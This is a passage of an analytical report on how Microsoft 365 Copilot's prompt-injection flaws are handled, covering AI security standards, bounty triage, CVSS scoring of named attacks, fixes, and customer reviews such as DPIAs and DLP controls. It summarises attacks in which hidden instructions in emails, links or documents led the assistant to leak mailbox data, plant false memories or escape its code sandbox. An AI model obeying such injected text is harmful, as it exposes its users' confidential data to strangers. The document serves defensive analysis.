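Many developers outside Microsoft look to public standards. In July 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-218A, an AI supplement to its general framework for secure software development. It gives high priority to training staff in the threats to AI models, and recommends extending guardrails "beyond the traditional SDLC" (software development life cycle). It also suggests that a person review security checks above a certain level of risk.

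The supplement focuses on developing models, and much of its advice is about protecting training data and model weights. It does not cover deploying or operating AI systems. That leaves a gap for office assistants, because a hostile email arrives while the assistant is in use. A company could follow NIST's advice and learn little about what to do when a stranger's text and a private file end up in the same context.

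Another NIST project could fill the gap. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an "overlay" is a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for several kinds of AI, including assistants built on language models, single agents and groups of agents. NIST last updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, when it renamed the project to comply with an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The only draft overlay text on the page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. The overlays for assistants and agents were still proposals more than a year after the project began.

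European standards have moved faster. ETSI, a European standards body, first issued its security requirements for AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223, on which David C bases his recommendations. They became a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The introduction to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, and include evaluating threats, testing, and monitoring the system's behaviour once it is in use.

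According to AI News, the standard requires threat modelling during design to cover attacks specific to AI, and requires developers to restrict functions the system does not need. If a product only needs to process text, for example, the developer must manage the risk from the model's unused ability to process images. This is a good rule for an assistant that only summarises mail, which does not need to run code or load pictures from the web. It is harder to apply to a product like Copilot, whose vendor can argue that somebody will need almost any function.

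ETSI's standard still defines "sanitisation" in an older sense, as cleaning and validating input to remove errors and malicious content. Developers can do that with an order number, but nobody can be sure that an email has been cleared of malicious content. An assessor who asked only whether a product sanitises its input might accept a classifier like the one EchoLeak bypassed.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten in August and linked the risks to NIST's work and the CWE catalogue. The list is guidance, not a standard, but its advice on prompt injection is the most direct. It tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A team can show this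 in a diagram by placing the model on the untrusted side of the trust boundary. Excessive agency, which none of the three methods in the company study covered, rose from sixth place to third.

### Has practice changed?

Advice has clearly changed since 2024, but there is much less evidence that developers follow it. Microsoft's measures of success would be a good start, but the company has not published results for its own products. Outside researchers found all the published Copilot flaws from EchoLeak to ReLeak. That is not enough to judge Microsoft's own reviews, because flaws that its reviewers catch before release normally never become public.

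ReLeak is a limited test of the new lifecycle. Cato reported the three attacks in July and August 2026, about five months after Microsoft described SDL for AI, and any reviews Microsoft had done by then had not closed those routes. But at least one affected feature, the code interpreter, dates from April 2025, before the February announcement. A fairer test would be whether features designed after February 2026 have fewer flaws of this kind, and it is too early to know.

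Prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone, but the practitioners OWASP consulted put it first. OWASP offers the more hopeful explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true of some teams, but the low count could also mean that few attacks were attempted or that thefts went unnoticed.

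The limited evidence on individual developers and reviewers is less encouraging. David C wrote in December 2025 that many security professionals with experience of web applications misunderstood prompt injection because they thought it was like SQL injection. His impression comes from conversations, not a survey, but he talks to such people as part of his job. The seven developers at the company in Díaz Ferreyra's study had not recognised some of the threats to their own product. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, written for security staff and AI developers, says that people outside AI development roles do not yet widely understand many aspects of these systems.

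The primer compares evaluating large models to acceptance testing, in which a customer checks that software meets its requirements before using it. The comparison may mislead security reviewers who are used to tests that pass or fail. An evaluation for prompt injection measures how often attacks succeed, and somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable for an assistant that can read the whole mailbox.

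David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, by which time developers had built SQL into websites everywhere, mostly without protection. A decade of leaks then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. Assistant developers have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The closest substitute would be defaults in the code around the model, such as a mail tool that refuses outside recipients unless the developer allows them, and an app that loads no images from outside. These defaults would make an assistant safer even if its developer had never heard of prompt injection.

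## How vendors rate, fix and disclose the flaws

However safe a product's defaults are, people will find flaws in it after release, and software companies have a long-established way of handling them. Suppose the manufacturer runs a shop program on its own server, and a researcher discovers that the order-number box allows SQL injection. The researcher reports the flaw to the program's vendor. The vendor's security staff reproduce it, decide whether it is a real vulnerability and rate its severity, a step called triage. The vendor then registers a CVE number, writes a patch and publishes an advisory listing the affected versions. The manufacturer's IT staff check the list against what they have installed, test the patch on a spare machine and then install it on the server.

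Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw, which is the first step in getting it fixed. Rewards for reporting flaws, usually called bug bounties, were available at 40% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies.

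### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

Triage staff compare what a program did with what it should have done. An order page, for example, should return one order or an error, so if it runs injected SQL, that is plainly a fault. An assistant has no specification that exact. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that an assistant is specified to respond helpfully, and a researcher who gets an unhelpful response may only have found something the model has always done.

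Microsoft's triage staff rate reports using a table called the "bug bar". Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to it for machine learning, and in August 2023 Microsoft announced a separate classification for AI systems in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The current version rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains from it.

| What the injection allows | Severity |
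| --- | --- |
| Stealing another user's data, or taking privileged actions as that user, with no user interaction | Critical |
| The same, with one or more clicks by the user | Important |
| Influencing or manipulating the output | None listed |

Microsoft reasons that any text in a model's input is there to influence the output, so influence alone is not a flaw. It counts an injection as a vulnerability only when the injection has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. Triage staff can check for such an impact, and they do not have to open a case for every document that produces an odd summary.

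The rule's weakness is that a flaw's impact depends on the rest of the product, which keeps changing. Suppose a researcher shows that an email from Hansen can make Copilot add a web address to a document it is drafting. Nothing leaves the company, so Microsoft closes the report. Months later, another Microsoft team adds a background service that opens the addresses in new documents. The same email can now steal data, but nobody has a reason to reopen the report. This example is invented, but ReLeak's document attack worked through a service of that kind.

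The rule also assigns no severity to a false answer. If an attacker uses Hansen's hijacked account to get a new bank account number into a summary, and the employee sends a payment to it, the attacker has neither taken data nor acted through the employee's account. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, as in or out of scope, with no severity rating. The nearest category covers false information meant to deceive the public, which hardly fits a summary that one person reads. However, Microsoft reserves the right to classify cases the table leaves out.

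### Reports that vendors turn away

Of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, ten accept reports of prompt injection and four exclude them. Three accept reports of jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, and eight exclude them. Google says it excludes jailbreaking because it affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason to exclude jailbreaking, but it doesn't apply to an instruction hidden in an email from someone else.

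For AI flaws in general, eight vendors exclude reports without demonstrable impact, and seven exclude behaviour they regard as expected of a model. Five mention results that a researcher cannot reproduce, four call the risk low, and two say they cannot patch the problem. OpenAI says in its policy that some issues "cannot be fixed directly", and GitHub accepts a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability.

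How a researcher describes a flaw therefore affects whether the vendor accepts the report. Vendors that mention unauthorised actions or access to other customers' data almost always accept reports of them. A researcher who reports that an assistant follows instructions in emails may be turned down, while one who reports being able to read another customer's mail gets a case number, even if both have found the same flaw.

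Microsoft followed the impact rule closely in handling two attacks on Copilot's code sandbox. When Bernard's team gained root inside the sandbox in 2025, Microsoft rated the flaw moderate, fixed it and paid nothing. Rubrik's ChatMate broke out of the sandbox and reached user data, and Microsoft paid $48,000. Adam Logue's fake login button did leak emails, but Microsoft paid him no bounty because it ruled that the office version of Copilot was outside its reward programme. On its page for a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, Microsoft invites reports from participants in a live hacking event.

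Microsoft's published Copilot bounty rules required even in-scope flaws to be Critical or Important and reproducible on the latest version. Reproducibility is a sensible requirement for ordinary software but a poor test of attacks on language models, which may work only some of the time. If an attack email works one time in 20 and the triage engineer tries it ten times, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that every attempt fails.

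Vendors have to limit what they investigate because the number of reports is growing fast. According to 2025 figures from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, quoted by tianpan.co, prompt injection findings rose by 540% and the number of programmes that cover AI rose by 270%. That is roughly 70% more injection findings per programme that covers AI.

### How SearchLeak got 6.5 and EchoLeak 9.3

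Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "Critical", its highest rating, but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. Microsoft chooses the label itself, while CVSS version 3.1 calculates a base score from the answers to eight multiple-choice questions. Four concern the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, concerns whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component.

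Each answer has a fixed number. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official advisory for SearchLeak, describes an attack over a network, of low complexity, that needs no privileges but does need a user's action. The loss of confidentiality is high, and there is no other damage. That gives

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

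The sum is about 6.43, and CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.5. If the attack needed no click, the 0.62 factor would be 0.85 and the score would be 7.5. If the scope also changed, CVSS would use a different impact formula and multiply the total by 1.08. The table shows how different answers raise the score from SearchLeak's to EchoLeak's.

| Answers | Score | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- |
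| One click, scope unchanged, only confidentiality lost | 6.5 | Microsoft, for SearchLeak |
| No click, otherwise the same | 7.5 | National Vulnerability Database, for both flaws |
| No click, scope changed | 8.6 | Neither, for these two flaws |
| No click, scope changed, some loss of integrity | 9.3 | Microsoft, for EchoLeak |

The click accounts for only 1.0 of the 2.8 points between Microsoft's two scores. The rest comes from scope and integrity, which are matters of judgement. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated both differently from Microsoft for EchoLeak, according to the record at GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database. NVD's integrity rating seems right, since EchoLeak only copied data, although one could argue that the attacker also altered Copilot's answer. There seems to be no good reason to rate the two flaws differently on scope, because in both, Copilot exposed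 data from the user's mailbox and files through another Microsoft service.

NVD made its own mistake in scoring SearchLeak. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that on 8 June, four days after Microsoft published its score of 6.5, NVD added a score of 7.5 on the basis that the attack needed no user interaction. The attack did require the user to click. NVD's analysts may have worked from Microsoft's one-sentence description, which does not mention the click.

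Some press reports confused these ratings. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) correctly gives both scores. The Next Web reports that NVD also scored the flaw 6.5, but the change history contradicts this. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports a rating of "10/10 critical", which neither Microsoft nor NVD gave. The figure probably comes from Varonis' statement, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, that Microsoft had given the flaw its "max severity rating", which refers to the severity label, not the numerical score.

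The Critical label is also puzzling because Microsoft's AI bug bar rates a theft that needs a click as Important. Microsoft calls the bug bar a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain the higher label, but it gives no reason in the advisory. Microsoft also labelled CoSnitch Critical, though that attack needed a click too.

CoSnitch's score of 8.8 is harder to defend. Microsoft rated the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, although its advisory lists the impact as "Information Disclosure". CoSnitch could plant false memories, so some loss of integrity is reasonable. But Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) does not describe any loss of service, and if Microsoft had rated the loss of availability as none, the score would have been 8.1. This flaw in the consumer product scored higher than a similar one that exposed companies' mailboxes.

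### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no input for how often an attack works. The closest is attack complexity, which is rated "low" or "high", and "low" means that an attacker can expect repeatable success. Microsoft chose "low" for EchoLeak, even though Copilot had to retrieve the email and the model had to follow its instructions. A "high" rating would have lowered the score from 9.3 to 7.5. An attack that works 1% of the time can get the same score as one that always works, and nobody has published a success rate for EchoLeak.

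A percentage would not settle the matter, because an attacker can retry with almost no effort. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses a separate set of questions that partly captures this. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total, but that there was no known exploitation.

CVSS version 3.1 also handles user interaction poorly. EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question, yet both Microsoft and NVD rated it as needing no interaction. Had Microsoft counted the question as interaction, its score would have been 8.2. CVSS version 4.0, published in 2023, has a middle setting for attacks that need only ordinary user activity. That setting fits EchoLeak much better, but the flaw's record has only version 3.1 scores.

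The base score also does not reflect whose assistant the attacker has reached, though a chief executive's Copilot can open far more than an intern's. Customers can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but that helps them mainly when they have patches to prioritise.

### How long the fixes took

The dates below come from researchers, databases and press reports.

| Attack | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix | Bounty |
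| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months | Not known |
| Reprompt (consumer) | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 4½ months | Not known |
| CoSnitch (consumer) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months | Not known |
| ChatMate | February 2026 | April 2026 | About 2 months | $48,000 |
| SearchLeak | Not known | By 4 June 2026 | Probably at least 5 weeks | Not known |
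| ReLeak, code interpreter | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks | Not known |
| ReLeak, documents | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 12 to 15 weeks | Not known |
| ReLeak, Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks | Not known |

SiliconANGLE (2025) says EchoLeak was reported in January. Only Techworm dates the fix to May, but it was certainly in place when Aim published on 11 June. The dates for Reprompt come from BeyondMachines, and those for ReLeak from the Italian news site Punto Informatico and Infosecurity Magazine. The period for SearchLeak is a minimum, because OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April, presumably after Varonis had reported the flaw.

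Higher scores did not bring faster fixes. ChatMate and CoSnitch both scored 8.8, yet CoSnitch took about four times as long to fix. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* describes the flaw behind ChatMate's sandbox escape as a path traversal in Azure's container software. In a path traversal, a type of flaw programmers have known how to fix for decades, software accepts a file path that leads outside the folder it is supposed to stay in.

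CoSnitch combined a link that ran a prompt, Copilot's ability to fetch web pages, and its memory. People use all of these features, so Microsoft had to stop the abuse without removing them. ReLeak shows a similar pattern, in that Microsoft closed the route through the code interpreter first. Cutting a sandbox off from the internet should inconvenience nobody if it is already documented as having no access, whereas Bing and the document service have other users. This explanation is a guess from a few cases, and the two consumer flaws may have had lower priority.

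Customers did not know about any of these flaws while Microsoft was fixing them. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, to avoid helping criminals, but a criminal could find the same flaw independently. Microsoft's CoSnitch advisory credits two people besides the Varonis researcher, one of them a Microsoft employee, so more than one person may have found at least part of that flaw. Varonis saw no evidence that anybody had used it in an attack.

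### Fixes that customers never install

Microsoft fixed all these flaws on its own servers. For customers this is in many ways better than a patch, because they don't have to install anything and no company stays vulnerable for a year because its IT department is understaffed. The shop program's maker, by contrast, depends on its customers to install updates.

In exchange, customers lose the ability to test the repair on a spare machine first, postpone it if it breaks something, or compare the old code with the new. The EchoLeak record has a dash in place of the affected version, so scanners that look for outdated software have no version number to check for.

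The advisories contain very little detail. Microsoft described SearchLeak as a command injection that lets an attacker "disclose information over a network", and told customers that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that they needed to do nothing. The advisory does not mention links, Bing or the search page. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and a third flaw, CVE-2026-26129, all have the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Microsoft classed EchoLeak as a general injection weakness and SearchLeak and CoSnitch as command injection, so anyone searching by the weakness catalogue's entry for prompt injection would miss all three.

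Two of ReLeak's three records were still empty when Cato published its report on 3 December, more than two weeks after the fixes, so customers learned more from Cato than from the official catalogue. Microsoft says it publishes these records for transparency, and a cloud company that wanted to hide its flaws would not give them numbers.

Customers most need an advisory to tell them how to check whether anyone used the flaw against them before the fix. For SearchLeak, Varonis recommends looking for Copilot search links that contain encoded text and for unusual requests to Bing's image service. Microsoft could include such advice in its advisories without helping attackers much, since the flaw is already fixed.

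Automated rankings designed for flaws with installable patches can also mislead. EPSS is a daily estimate of the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 it was 7.2% for EchoLeak, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. Attackers may well still be trying to exploit EchoLeak, but a security team that ranked flaws by EPSS would put it near the top of its list, even though Microsoft had fixed it 18 months earlier.

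### Closing an exit or removing the cause

"Fully mitigated" is accurate about the route the researcher reported, but Copilot may still follow instructions in an email, and no CVE covers that tendency. Zenity Labs wrote in 2025 that the image route had been public for over two years and that the problem needed managing and could not simply be patched.

Microsoft compares its approach with protections such as the stack canary, which stop memory errors from turning into working attacks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a canary guards every function compiled with it, including those with undiscovered bugs, while a block on one Bing address covers only that address. Software makers also repair memory errors when they find them, but against prompt injection they can offer only the block.

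A general rule can replace several such blocks. Removing clickable diagrams closed a whole class of routes, and a rule that no server on the image list may fetch an address supplied from outside would do the same. These fixes are closer to a canary, but they are harder for the vendor to make because other products may rely on the behaviour they remove.

The manufacturer's security staff may keep a count of unpatched vulnerabilities for each product. Copilot's count will nearly always be zero, because Microsoft usually publishes a flaw only after fixing it. It was zero in July 2026, when SearchLeak was fixed, CoSnitch was seven months old and still secret, and Cato was about to report the first of the ReLeak flaws.

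## How organisations review the tools they buy

Security staff will probably treat a count of zero unpatched vulnerabilities as one more reassurance before approving a product. Suppose the manufacturer is deciding whether to buy Copilot for its purchasing department. The security team sends the vendor a questionnaire and asks for audit certificates. The privacy officer writes a data protection assessment, a few dozen employees try the product, and a manager approves the purchase. Such reviews do find problems, but an assistant could pass every step and still obey instructions in a well-written email from Hansen.

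### Questionnaires and certificates

A vendor questionnaire is a long list of questions about how the vendor runs its business, such as whether it encrypts stored data and closes the accounts of staff who leave. The manufacturer could add "Does the product protect against prompt injection?" Microsoft could truthfully answer yes, because it has a classifier, and could have said the same the day before Aim reported EchoLeak. The manufacturer would learn more from questions that require a list or a number, such as which servers the app may load images from, or which actions an agent can take without a click.

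Large vendors usually answer questionnaires by pointing to independent audits. In a SOC 2 audit, an auditor compares the vendor's controls with criteria for security, confidentiality and similar matters, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Microsoft commissions a Type 2 examination of Office 365 every year, and anyone with a subscription or a free trial account can download the report. Microsoft added Copilot to its audits later. Microsoft's georgerozo (2025) wrote in *Staying Ahead of Compliance* that the Type 1 audits included Copilot and that Type 2 coverage would follow in 2026.

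An auditor might check whether a second engineer approved each code change, or how quickly the vendor withdrew access from people who left. EchoLeak would have been possible even if every engineer had followed these procedures, because the link filter missed a notation that nobody had thought of.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation manages information security systematically, by identifying its risks, assigning them to people and reviewing them. ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. According to Neowin, Microsoft 365 Copilot was first certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2025, and an outside auditor renewed the certificate in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the auditor recorded no departures from the standard and suggested no improvements. The audit's scope includes governance, risk assessment, human oversight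 and supplier management.

Rubrik reported ChatMate to Microsoft in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April. In March, Copilot therefore had a clean certificate and a serious flaw that Microsoft already knew about. Microsoft describes the certificate as confirming that the company applies the framework needed to manage AI risks, and fixing a reported flaw within about two months is consistent with that. Buyers would be wrong to treat the certificate as a measure of how hard Copilot is to fool.

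### Data protection assessments

European and British law requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Public bodies often publish theirs, so outsiders can see what the reviewers considered.

Davenport's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) assesses Copilot for NHS.net Connect, the email and collaboration service that health organisations in England share, and lists five risks.

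| Risk | Rating before measures | Rating after measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak file permissions let Copilot show users what they should not see | Medium | Low |
| Unauthorised access leads to a data breach | Medium | Low |
| Users misuse data after a breach | Low | Low |
| Staff who change jobs keep their old access | Medium | Low |
| Web searches send data outside the UK and EU | Medium | Not decided |

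The assessment mentions prompt injection only once, in a list of Microsoft's built-in protections, and does not list it as a risk. It is dated 28 July 2025, nearly seven weeks after Aim published EchoLeak.

The omission probably goes back to the description of how Copilot works. In Davenport's account, a user types a prompt and Copilot adds the user's own content. The account leaves out who wrote that content, so a reviewer who follows it won't see that outsiders may have written some of it. The measures are based on the same account and include training, an acceptable use policy and tighter permissions. Only the tighter permissions would limit what an attacker could steal through a hostile email. The policy also makes users responsible for checking Copilot's answers, which helps when Copilot invents a figure but doesn't prevent a theft like EchoLeak, in which the answer on the screen may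 be accurate.

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) form has a heading for security controls and a table for risks, so prompt injection could have been included by adding one row. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a template to adapt, based on a sample from the Irish regulator, and leaves the customer responsible for the result. A vendor's template saves work, but a customer who only fills in the blanks is unlikely to add risks that the template doesn't list.

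Dutch public bodies have pressed Microsoft harder than most. In early 2025, according to Privacy-Web, the government's supplier management office, SLM, and the municipalities' security service advised against using Copilot until Microsoft had dealt with four high privacy risks. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, had already advised its members similarly. By September, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) listed two medium and nine low risks, with the low ratings conditional on each institution taking the recommended precautions. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in answers and Microsoft's retention of some usage data for 18 months. According to Microsoft's own account, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), SLM and SURF reassessed the product in May 2026 and left their advice unchanged.

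Microsoft changed a product worldwide because a few large customers said publicly what they would not accept. The same customers could ask Microsoft which of its servers will fetch a web address supplied by an outsider. They would first need to see that question as their responsibility, but a privacy assessment focuses its writers more on what the vendor does with the data than on what an outsider could make the product do.

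### The pilot and the signature

In a pilot, a small group of employees uses the product for a few months and reports on it. The NHS ran one before offering Copilot more widely, and Davenport says it was meant to gather feedback on whether a wider release was feasible. That is useful to know, but everyone in a pilot is trying to make the product work, and nobody is sending it hostile email. If the manufacturer's 40 testers report no thefts, the manufacturer still can't use the rule of three to estimate the risk, because the rule needs a count of attempted attacks. Probably nobody would have noticed a successful theft either.

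The NHS assessment ends with a statement that the responsible official has approved the remaining risks. In the published copy, however, the remaining risk from web searches is still marked "TBC", with a margin note that the decision is pending, although web search was already on by default for every Copilot user. The unfinished row is a small matter, and the NHS deserves credit for making it public, but it shows how easily a product can go into use before the owner of a listed risk has decided whether to accept it. The assessment did not list prompt injection as a risk.

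### Why an approval goes out of date

The manufacturer may never review Copilot Chat, because it approved Microsoft 365 years ago and there may be no new purchase to prompt a check. Windows Central reports that Copilot Chat began to appear inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote for people with a Microsoft 365 licence, and ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* dates the start to September 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that AI often arrives inside updates, where organisations with few resources struggle to understand or control it.

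Products keep changing after they have been reviewed. In January 2026 Anthropic became one of Microsoft's subcontractors for Copilot, so some customers' data began to go to a company that their assessments did not mention. Jose Lugo, a consultant who advises companies on this work, writes in *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026) that Microsoft's contract typically gives customers 30 days to object to such a change before they accept it by default. He estimates that updating an existing assessment takes half a day to a day. That seems modest for one change, but the code interpreter, Cowork and Autopilot also arrived within about 20 months, and each changes what a hostile email could do.

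Customers can do only limited testing themselves. A manufacturer that uses Copilot can send hostile emails to its own copy, as outside researchers do, within the limits of its contract. But it cannot see the classifier's verdicts or the model's full input, and it cannot stop the product from changing during the few hundred trials needed for a useful estimate.

Logs are also incomplete. Microsoft's early controls for keeping Copilot away from labelled files had no alerts or audit records, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), so administrators could hardly tell when a rule had blocked anything. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* describes a glitch criticised in September 2025 for allowing false audit logs. The NHS keeps Copilot's prompts and answers for 180 days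 and retrieves them through a formal forensic request, but in EchoLeak those records would not have identified the malicious email.

Refusing a tool also carries a risk, because employees may turn to assistants of their own. Kimmijser warns of the security risks of uncontrolled "bring your own AI". Microsoft benefits from that warning, but it is fair. If an employee pastes the Hansen contract into a personal chatbot, the manufacturer's permissions and logs no longer cover that copy, and a sensitivity label may not prevent this. When a customer asked under an event notice by Emily_Perina (2026) whether labels stop people uploading a document to other AI tools, a Microsoft employee replied that a label alone does not. If the label also encrypts the file, the other tool cannot read the contents, and a separate rule on the employee's computer can block the upload.

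### What a customer can control

The manufacturer cannot fix Copilot, but it can decide much of what Copilot reads and does. The table groups the main controls by the part of an attack they affect.

| Control | Keeps hostile text out | Limits what can leak | Closes a way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File permissions | No | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity labels, with a rule for Copilot | No | Yes, for labelled items | No |
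| Hiding SharePoint sites from Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Excluding email from outside | Yes, for email | No | No |
| Turning off web search | Yes, for web pages | No | Perhaps |
| Removing a connector | Yes, for that source | Yes, for that source | Yes, if it can send data |
| Removing an agent's tools | No | Sometimes | Yes, for those tools |
| Logging | No | No | No |

Most of the customer's controls limit what data can leak. The routes that EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak used to send data out were in the app's display of answers and in Microsoft's own servers, where the customer has no setting to block them. Logging doesn't stop leaks by itself, but without it nobody can tell whether the other controls are working.

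File permissions are the oldest of these controls and probably the most neglected. *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from IBD, the Dutch municipalities' security service, lists poorly restricted SharePoint files as an important risk and says Copilot can reach them even if the user lacks the necessary access. Taken literally, that conflicts with Microsoft's account that Copilot opens only what the user may open. The IBD more likely meant files that a user can technically open but should not read. The NHS has this problem on a large scale because many organisations share one tenant. A file set to "public" is open to every user of the service, and Copilot may include it in an answer to any of them.

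Before assistants, a file shared too widely was fairly safe as long as nobody knew where it was, but an assistant that searches by meaning can find it anyway. The manufacturer should fix its permissions before it buys licences, starting with the files that would do the most harm if exposed, since checking every folder could take a year. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting hides whole sites from Copilot, which suits sites it never needs.

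An employee or an automatic rule labels an individual document "Confidential", and a data loss prevention (DLP) rule controls what may happen to documents with that label. According to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*, the rules for Copilot are separate from the rules for mail, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams. A company that already stops staff from emailing confidential files to outsiders therefore needs another rule to stop Copilot from reading them.

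Ordinary data-sharing rules also matter. The NHS has one for its Copilot users that detects data such as NHS numbers and passport numbers in email and Teams messages and restricts outsiders' access to them. This rule should detect an agent emailing a patient's NHS number to a stranger, but it would miss the same number inside an image address that the employee's browser requests, because the request is neither an email nor a Teams message. An attacker could also have the assistant disguise the number first, as Logue did by rewriting emails in hexadecimal.

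Until mid-2026, Copilot's own rules protected labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files only in SharePoint and OneDrive, so Copilot could still process a copy saved on a laptop. Microsoft announced the extension to all locations in February in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), and Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gives June as the revised completion date. Microsoft explained that in the 2025 preview, a protected item could still appear among an answer's sources, although its contents could not. If the purchasing employee had put the price limit in the note's file name, such as "Hansen, walk away above 12.40", the label would not have hidden it.

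Web search needs a separate decision because it is on by default. In the NHS, Copilot turns the user's prompt into a search query, which may contain personal data, and sends it to Bing's public search service. SURF advises schools and universities to block web search. Blocking it also keeps hostile web pages out of the assistant's context, but would probably not have stopped SearchLeak or ReLeak's Bing attack, in which the employee's browser contacted Bing to load a picture.

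### When Copilot summarised confidential emails

On 21 January 2026, customers began to report that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their organisations had rules to prevent it. In a notice to administrators dated 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) follows the notice through its updates. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by the 24th. According to GMX's account of a BBC report, the notice also appeared on a support dashboard for the NHS.

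Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, which is true in that the emails were in the users' own mailboxes. But a company writes such a rule to keep certain text out of the assistant's context, even when the user is allowed to read it, partly because a prompt injection can leak whatever is in the context.

If the purchasing employee had emailed the head of purchasing the maximum price for Hansen and labelled the email confidential, the copy in the head of purchasing's inbox would have stayed protected. But Copilot could have read the copy in the employee's Sent Items for at least three weeks. An attacker with a working injection could have stolen the price during that time, though they would have needed lucky timing. Nobody has reported such a theft.

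The fault was in ordinary code, so a test with one labelled message in each folder would have revealed it. Office 365 for IT Pros makes the same complaint, noting that confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items. Its author later tried such a test by sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. The fault had been fixed by then, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

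Microsoft did not say whether the fault had always existed or began with an update. If it had always existed, every customer who relied on the rule had been wrong about it since switching it on. The NHS assessment of July 2025, for example, relies on label rules to keep Copilot away from files marked "Official Sensitive". The fault affected emails and not files, so those rules may have worked, but the assessment doesn't describe any test of them.

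### How many organisations check

The World Economic Forum's survey, published in January 2026, is the best recent evidence on how common such reviews are. In it, 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% is made up of 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations do so once.

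According to AB magazine, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics, and security leaders from civil society and the public sector. They are not a random sample of organisations, and people who answer a long questionnaire about cybersecurity probably work in places that take it seriously, so the true share of companies with any such process is likely to be lower. The 27-point rise is too large to dismiss, though a change in who answered could explain part of it.

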